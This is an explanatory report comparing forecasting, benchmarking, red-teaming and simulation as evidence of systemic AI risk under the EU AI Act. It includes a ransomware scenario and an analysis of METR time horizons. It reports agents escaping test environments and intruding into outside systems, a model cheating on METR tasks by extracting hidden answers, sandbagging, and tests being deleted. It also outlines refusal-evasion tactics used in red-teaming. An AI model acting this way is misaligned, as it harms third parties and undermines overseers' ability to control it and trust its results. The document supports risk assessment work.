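# Gathering evidence of systemic AI risk: forecasting, benchmarking, red-teaming and simulation compared

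## Systemic risk and the four ways of gathering evidence about it

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The most capable of these models could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by guiding an inexperienced group through making a biological weapon. Developers who want to release such a model, and the authorities who supervise them, therefore need evidence of how likely such harm is and how severe it would be. Most of that evidence comes from forecasting, benchmarking, red-teaming and simulation.

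In the European Union, gathering this evidence is a legal duty. The AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced models, meaning the organisations that develop these models and place them on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these obligations include evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. The stricter rules apply to models whose computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

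Providers can find the details of an assessment in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. This report calls that chapter "the Code". Thirteen independent experts developed the whole code of practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

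Signing the Code is voluntary. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter, and does not list Meta. The page gives the Code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and mentions no amendment. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, although the drafters add that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign must meet the same legal obligations in another way.

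### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the many companies and products that depend on it.

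The condition about high-impact capabilities makes the definition relative, because the frontier moves and a model that was among the most advanced two years ago may no longer be. A scheduling model that makes mistakes in one hospital can do real damage, but the risk is not systemic because the damage stays in that hospital and does not stem from frontier capabilities. Samwald and colleagues also list features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic but are not necessary: it may unfold faster than anyone can respond, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm.

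Whatever else a provider finds, it must always assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A model might make it much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons, or might increase the damage they can do.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include goals that depart from human intent, deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour.
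- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. The drafters are especially concerned with long exchanges in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

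Before the text was final, representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the Act objected to its treatment of risks outside these four risks. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they said a draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary, which they said the negotiators had never intended. The final text partly addresses their objection. Fundamental rights are one of five broad types of risk in which a provider must look for further systemic risks, and the examples it must consider include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But the provider decides whether any risk it finds there is systemic, whereas it must treat the risk from biological weapons as systemic. The evidence on rights will probably be thinner as a result.

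### Capability, propensity and the quality of a test

A model's capability and its propensity are easy to confuse. Capability is what the model can do when someone pushes it to do its best. A model that writes a working exploit after fifty attempts with the right tools has that capability, even if it refuses the same request from an ordinary user. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A coding assistant that sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program shows a propensity, even if nobody asked it to delete the test. Misuse by people depends heavily on capability. Loss of control depends on both, since a model has to be able to escape oversight and also act to escape it.

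Elicitation means using tools, prompts, computing time or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. For example, a model might solve one chemistry problem in five when it answers at once, but three in five when it has a search engine and an hour to work. The lower figure would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Samwald and colleagues therefore ask providers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario under study, and to reproduce the tools the model will have in ordinary use. Providers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model during a test.

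The Code's standard for a good evaluation has three parts. Internal validity is the degree to which a result is correct for the test setting itself. If the exam questions were in a model's training data, its high score reflects memory, and the result is wrong even for that exam. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network with no defenders may fail against a company whose staff watch for intruders. Reproducibility means that others who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results, as when a second laboratory reruns the same 200 tasks and gets about the same success rate.

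A test can have one of these qualities without the others. The exam with leaked questions may be perfectly reproducible, since every laboratory that repeats it will get the same inflated score. Evaluators can support internal validity with large samples, repeated runs and close reading of what the model did. External validity is harder to demonstrate, and the drafters make the fairly modest suggestion that evaluators document the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is.

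### The four methods

The Code's glossary defines elicitation and validity but none of the four methods, so the definitions here follow common usage.

Forecasting means estimating future capabilities or real-world events from trends, past frequencies or expert judgement. A forecaster may extend a line through the results of successive models, count how often a certain kind of attack has happened, or ask a panel of specialists for probabilities. The forecast is a probability, a date or a range. Forecasting is the only one of the four methods that can be used before the model in question exists.

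A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run the same way on every model so that they can compare scores between models and over time. It may consist of several hundred virology questions, or of programming problems that a computer checks automatically.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for harmful behaviour or broken safeguards. The tasks are not fixed, so a tester who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another language, then build on whatever works. Red-teaming typically produces a concrete failure and a record of how the tester caused it. Security specialists also use the term for trial break-ins at a company's own networks and buildings, which the Code calls for as part of protecting the model against theft.

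In a simulation, researchers place a model or people in an artificial environment, population or exercise and observe what happens over time. Examples are a mock company in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps) handles the e-mail for a week, a population of artificial voters exposed to propaganda, and an exercise in which officials respond to an invented attack. Researchers use simulations to study sequences of events and interactions that a single question and answer cannot capture.

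These methods can overlap. A practice network with a fixed list of targets and a scoring rule is both a simulated environment and a benchmark, and if the evaluators then have people attack it with the model's help, it is also a red-teaming exercise. Instead of classifying such an exercise, it is more useful to ask whether its conclusion depends on the fixed scoring, the adversary's search, or the course of events over time.

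### Where the Code places them

Samwald and colleagues put forecasting in a different category from benchmarking, red-teaming and simulation. It falls under Measure 3.1, which covers model-independent information, defined as information that is not tied to a specific model but can inform the assessment of several. The measure lists forecasting of general trends, such as algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use, alongside literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses and expert interviews. It also lists reviews of training data, which is odd because training data normally belongs to a particular model.

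Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations. Its examples include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and human uplift studies, which measure how much more people achieve with the model than with the other means available to them. It also lists model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait in order to study it, and proxy evaluations, which replace classified material with a harmless stand-in. Providers choose from these examples to suit the model and the risk, but they must do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

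The division matters because a forecast of general trends cannot show what one particular model can do. Suppose a well-supported trend puts the best models at the level of a professional network intruder by next summer. A provider with a finished model still has to test it to find out whether it is ahead of the trend, behind it, or unusually strong in cyberattack and weak elsewhere. But a test such as a benchmark does not measure conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to attack a hospital or how well the hospital is defended. That information comes from incident data, experts and forecasts, and the provider needs it as well as the test results to estimate the probability of harm.

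The standard of proof also differs. Model evaluations must meet requirements of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, while model-independent information needs only a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk. A provider could therefore present a carefully documented benchmark beside a loosely argued forecast and meet the letter of both measures. This is a weakness, because forecasts enter the assessment at several points. Providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has yet reached, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Model-independent information must also inform the design of evaluations, so a poor forecast can lead to the wrong tests.

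A provider need not bring in independent external evaluators for a given risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. A model may count as such if its scores on the relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. If the benchmarks miss a new ability, this exemption would also remove one of the better chances of discovering it.

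### The steps of an assessment

In outline, a full assessment proceeds as follows.

1. Identify. The provider takes the four specified risks and searches for others, using past incidents, data from monitoring and information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
2. Write scenarios. For each risk it describes how the model could contribute to the harm, as a chain of events.
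3. Gather evidence. It collects model-independent information and runs evaluations, normally with independent external evaluators in addition to its own staff. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.
4. Estimate. It works out the pathways to harm and states probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".
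5. Decide. It compares the result with risk tiers, levels it has committed itself to in advance, and leaves a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not proceed; it has to restrict or withhold the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Monitor. After release it follows what the model does in the world, through user feedback, incident reports, rewards for people who find faults, and access for outside researchers.

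The parts of the analysis may overlap and repeat, and the provider may have to start again after monitoring. The provider must complete the full process at least before putting the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues also ask for lighter tests during development, at trigger points that the provider chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation. These tests need not meet the full standard of rigour. The provider reports the results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means.

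### Enforcement up to December 2026

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, a delay that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement started on that date. It also names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, and introduces a whistleblower channel and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office.

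According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Of these powers, access to models is the most relevant to gathering evidence. Sorainen (2026), another law firm, reports that on 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for its own model evaluations, so officials do not have to rely on a provider's tests if they doubt them.

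The European Commission sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already contacted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the last weekend of the month.

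Some of the letters concerned copyright. In those on safety and security, according to Mondaq, the AI Office asked about independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. These questions concern how providers produce their evidence. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act.

Two sets of incidents gave these questions some urgency. Boursorama reports that in mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation during tests. The testing itself had exposed outsiders to harm, a risk that a provider has to consider when it gives a capable model tools and a possible route to the internet.

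Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. If so, incident data will undercount incidents, and estimates based on past frequencies will be too low.

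Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the models were being tested at the time. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Code gives that view some support, since its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that assessment should continue throughout a model's life, including development before release. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act. The same sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests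 for information and was assessing the replies.

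## Writing the risk as a scenario with questions to test

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test. It covers both a teenager guessing passwords and a state agency shutting down a power grid, and a model may help one a great deal and the other hardly at all. The first step is therefore to describe a specific chain of events, called a risk scenario.

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires scenarios for every systemic risk that a provider has identified. It requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", and does not list what a scenario must contain. The Code also requires providers to base their later risk modelling on these scenarios, so a provider that describes only attacks its model could not assist will find little risk.

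### Actor, target, route and harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a workable procedure that combines existing lists of actors, targets and vectors (types of attack). For cyberattack, the actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the vectors from a study of real incidents. These lists allow 560 combinations. The researchers remove implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those that have been common in the past. They also keep a few new ones that AI may make possible.

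*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), retains nine scenarios. Two pairs differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the researchers can examine whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. One selection rule was to keep only scenarios in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help. This rule needs care because the amount of help is part of what an assessment should establish. A provider that uses it should keep the rejected scenarios on file and review them when its models improve.

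The writer next decides how finely to divide the chain of events. Murray and colleagues split it until an expert can estimate each step, and leave out any step the attacker doesn't need. Small steps are easier to match with tests, since most benchmarks measure narrow abilities. But each split commits the writer to a particular path, and real attackers may take another. If records show how often break-ins succeed but not how, estimating the break-in as a single step may be more accurate than estimating five speculative ones.

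The procedure suits deliberate misuse best. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model takes the attacker's place. The paper does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

### A criminal group and a medium-sized company

One of the nine scenarios concerns ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The attackers are a group at OC3, the middle of RAND's scale, with about ten people and resources of about $1 million. They rent the ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. Samwald and colleagues describe almost the same group, with a budget of up to €1 million, in defining the outside attackers a provider should consider when protecting its model from theft.

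The target is a company with 75 to 250 employees that cannot operate without its computers, such as a logistics firm. It has good basic security but has not fixed a known flaw in a program that anyone can reach over the internet. The harm is economic. The group hopes for a ransom of about $100,000, and the downtime and data theft also harm the company.

The attack then proceeds in steps, and each step raises a question that the evidence must answer.

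1. Search. The group scans the internet for companies with the flaw. How many more companies can it attack in a year with the model's help?
2. Break in. It uses the flaw to run its own code on the company's server. How reliably can the model turn a published flaw into a working attack?
3. Spread. It steals passwords, gains administrator rights and moves to other machines. Does it reach the important systems if the defenders notice and react?
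4. Steal and encrypt. It copies confidential data and then encrypts the company's files. Can the group get the model to adapt the ransomware so that security software misses it, even though the provider has trained the model to refuse?
5. Extort. It demands money for the key and for keeping the data private. Does the model's help change how many companies pay, or how much?

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each succeed half the time once the group has reached them, one attack in eight succeeds. A model that makes the break-in certain to succeed raises this to one in four, but no further unless it also helps with the other steps.

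Some steps may barely depend on the model. Murray and colleagues had language models play security specialists, and these simulations predicted almost no gain in extortion, on the grounds that payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. Simulated experts are weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible, and it suggests that testing the model's skill at writing ransom notes would be a poor use of money.

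A single attack of this sort is a crime but not a systemic risk. The risk becomes systemic if a model helps so many groups, so often, that the effect on the Union market is significant. The scenario therefore also needs to include the number of groups and the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate these separately from the chance of success and the damage per attack, because a model can change one without the others. For example, a cheap assistant might lead new groups to attempt attacks without making the existing ones more skilled.

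### Five kinds of question

The questions about the ransomware group are of different kinds, and each kind calls for a different method.

| Kind of question | In the ransomware scenario | Method | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How able is the model? | How many of a fixed set of known flaws can it exploit? | Benchmark | Identical tasks and scoring make the result comparable between models. |
| What is the worst that a determined adversary can get from it? | Can a person with the group's skills get it to adapt ransomware despite its safeguards? | Red-teaming | The tester changes approach after each refusal, as a criminal would. |
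| What happens when actions and reactions follow one another? | Does the attack still succeed when the company disconnects machines and resets passwords? | Simulation | The outcome depends on timing and on what each side does next. |
| When will a capability arrive? | When will a model be able to carry out the whole attack without skilled help? | Forecasting from trends | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. |
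| How often will people attempt the harm? | How many such groups will there be, and how many companies will each attack in a year? | Forecasting from past frequencies and expert judgement | The answer depends on money, motives and policing, which tests of the model do not measure. |

Using a method for the wrong kind of question leads to mistakes. A model that refuses all 200 requests in a benchmark may still comply when a patient criminal finds a different wording. A red-teamer who obtains working ransomware once has shown that it is possible, but not how many groups will try. Past attack counts help predict next year's attacks only if next year's tools resemble last year's.

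Most of these questions also require comparing what the group can do with and without the model, which human uplift studies measure directly. Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence, but they rely on benchmarks because the other two are expensive and their results soon go out of date as new models appear. That is reasonable for researchers who want one method to work for many models. A provider about to release a particular model has less reason to make the same choice, because its evidence must hold first for that model.

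How a scenario treats safeguards also affects which questions remain open. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have got around the safeguards or are using a modified model whose parameters are public. Under this assumption, the model's refusals in step 4 offer no protection. The assumption is cautious and removes the need to test the refusals, but a provider that wants to count them as protection has to show that they withstand attack.

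### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Evidence about misuse can also be sorted by the strength of the claim it supports. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a paper from the AI ethics conference AIES, ask how likely people are to use a system X for a malicious purpose Y. They distinguish three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. These follow a "Stage 0", in which the assessor has to name the misuse. They give the example of an AI system with a synthetic voice breaking into air traffic radio and causing accidents, a possibility that might never occur to anyone. Assessors won't know to test for a misuse that nobody has thought of, but the open-ended testing that the Code requires offers some protection against such gaps.

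**Plausibility** means that X can do Y at all. Red-teaming is the usual method, and one success is enough to show it. Success at something close to Y may also be enough. For example, a system that designs new harmless chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. In the ransomware scenario, a tester who gets one working attack out of the model can claim that such help is possible, but not that it is reliable or better than the tools criminals already have.

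A model's failure at a task supports a much weaker claim than success would, because the model might have succeeded with better elicitation. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" before a task improved performance. They suggest training the model specifically for the dangerous task. If it still fails, it is less likely to have the ability in ordinary use, though this is not conclusive.

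**Performance** concerns how reliably and cheaply X does Y, and how much better it does so than the alternatives. Methods for testing it include benchmarks, experiments with people, and models of an attacker's costs. The comparison with alternatives can change the conclusion. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with a search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. If a model exploits 30 of 40 flaws and existing software exploits 28, the provider can claim a small advantage under test conditions, but not yet that criminals will use the model.

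**Observed use** means that people do use X for Y. Evidence comes from the provider's monitoring, investigators, journalists and incident databases. It should establish what people use the system for, who they are and how often they do it, since all three may differ from what the assessors expected. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

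A confirmed case shows that misuse occurs, but the number of known cases is only a minimum because criminals conceal what they do. Known cases may also be unrepresentative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may contain the events that attracted the most attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or severe.

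A provider has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, so its evidence of observed use must come from earlier models. Criminals who ignored those models may use a better one. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge this problem and suggest expert forecasts as a partial remedy, though they note that such forecasts have a mixed record on AI.

### Choosing a test because it already exists

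A common error is to choose a test because it is available and then present its result as evidence for the scenario. This is tempting because suitable tests are scarce. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or were marked by a language model. The two they used were Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the sort found in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

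Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is essential to some of the nine scenarios. The authors used the benchmarks for the steps that involve deception anyway, assuming that skill at the tested tasks gives some indication of skill at deception. Because they wrote the scenarios first and state this limitation, readers can discount the affected estimates.

A provider that runs Cybench because the software is ready and files the score under "ransomware" makes the mistake of starting from the test. The score is relevant to the break-in and perhaps to parts of the spread through the network, but Cybench's puzzles don't include a defender who reacts or a company that decides whether to pay. The provider should start from the scenario and write down, for each step, which test is relevant and which part of the step that test leaves out. Murray and colleagues also have domain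 experts confirm that a benchmark is relevant before anyone uses it for an estimate. If a step has no suitable test, the provider should record that and either develop one or ask experts for an estimate with wide margins.

### Deciding beforehand what a result would change

Even a well-chosen test is of little use if the provider has not said which result would change its decision. Suppose a model exploits 22 of 40 flaws. The provider may release the model anyway, arguing that real networks are harder to exploit than the test. If the model had exploited 8, the provider would have called the result reassuring and also released the model, so the test would have had no influence on the decision.

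According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations in established risk management set the criteria for acceptable risk before they begin the assessment. The Code partly follows this practice by requiring providers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The provider's framework containing these tiers must be final no later than four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission under Article 52(1) of the Act, and no later than two weeks before release. Neither deadline depends on when testing begins, so meeting both does not prove that the provider set the tiers before it had results.

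For the ransomware scenario, a provider could write its rule for acting on the results before testing begins. For example, it might restrict the model's help with attack code to verified security professionals if the model exploits more than 20 of the 40 flaws, or if a red-teamer with the group's skills obtains working ransomware within two days. If the red-teamer fails, the provider would run a simulation with active defenders before deciding if the model exploits 12 to 20 flaws, and keep its existing safeguards if it exploits fewer than 12. If the team cannot name any result that would change its plans, it should spend the money on a different test.

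The thresholds need reasons drawn from the scenario, such as an expert judgement that above 20 the group could attack companies it now passes over. Ziosi and colleagues criticise developers for commonly using capability thresholds in place of risk, often without considering who the attackers are or how the harm would come about, which makes it difficult to justify the safeguards attached to each threshold. They also warn that if a provider compares each model only with the one before, every release may look like a negligible increase in risk while the total keeps growing. In the ransomware scenario, the provider can avoid this by also comparing each new model with what the group could do without any AI.

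## Forecasting what models will be able to do and what harm will follow

In the ransomware scenario, forecasters have to estimate when a model will be able to run the whole attack without skilled help and how many groups will try it. They can project capabilities from trends in years of test scores, and estimate common crimes from past frequencies, which someone has usually recorded. For the worst harms, often neither kind of data exists, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgment.

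### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster picks a measure that can compare old and new models, plots each leading model's score against its release date, fits a curve and reads off when the curve reaches a level that matters. The forecaster should then repeat this with data from other periods and with other types of curve. If the date moves by a year, the forecast should be a range at least a year wide.

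The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark.
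2. It pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.
3. The model attempts each task several times, with tools.
4. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less. Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the scenario. It could be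 enough for a criminal group, which can try another company after failing at one, but not for software used in a hospital.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Models usually finish much faster, so it is not the time a model can work unattended. The people timed were also new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

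When METR released version 1.1 of its tasks in January 2026, it included a table with three doubling times, each for a different period. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take, at each rate, to grow from 12 hours, roughly that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to 160 hours, or four working weeks. This is a 13.3-fold increase, or 3.74 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 160 hours |
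|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 734 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 489 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 331 days |

Starting from February 2026, the three trend lines through the same data would put the arrival of the 160-hour model in January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028. The longest series combines old and new measurements because METR (2026) did not retest the oldest models, and the shortest includes few models.

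The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which delays the forecast arrival of a 160-hour model by 65 to 145 days. Switching from the fastest to the slowest doubling time delays it by 403 days.

A forecaster therefore needs a reason for preferring one slope over another. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, attributes the recent fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The essay predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing power and can no longer grow so quickly. The argument is plausible, but there is a competing one, discussed below, in which AI speeds up its own development.

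### Where the tasks run out

Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so a forecast of a 160-hour horizon extends the curve to more than five times the length of the longest task.

The data were sparse even for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 advanced through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original set had just 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts the trend over several years but not conclusions drawn from shorter periods. The uncertainty intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially.

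The estimated task lengths add further error. In METR's analysis, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

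Improving a model's results can also shorten its estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some earlier progress may therefore have looked fast because models were moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

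In June 2026, cheating largely prevented METR from measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, equivalent to about 400 days of progress at the fastest rate in the table and 900 at the slowest.

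METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. This is reasonable as a stopgap, but it assumes that Sol followed the trend, when the test was supposed to detect a model that had jumped far ahead of it.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations,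 they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. A note published by METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Even within AI research, real work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. A model with an 11-hour horizon on such work would succeed more than half the time in both groups.

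Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data of this kind show that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do, and that the gap is growing. He is persuasive that they overstate ability, but the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because OpenAI's series covers only seven months and success at least doubled in both groups. A provider should use the benchmark trend to decide when to test for an ability, but should not assume that the same horizon applies to an attack on a real company.

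### A change of pace

A fitted trend line assumes that progress will continue at the rate of the chosen period. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to check whether this still held there. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with great uncertainty.

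The 89-day doubling time covers nearly the same baseline period. If growth in the time horizon sped up in proportion, the wait for a 160-hour model would shrink from 331 days to about 165, or between 110 and 255 across METR's range. METR measured the acceleration on a different index, so this calculation is only an illustration. METR warns that the index contains easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

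Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much".

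Assumptions about acceleration can dominate a forecast. In a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. According to METR's note, changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and little data exists on its value.

### Starting from past frequencies

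Forecasts of harm usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The forecaster chooses a class of events, counts them, divides by the number of years or possible targets, and adjusts for what has changed.

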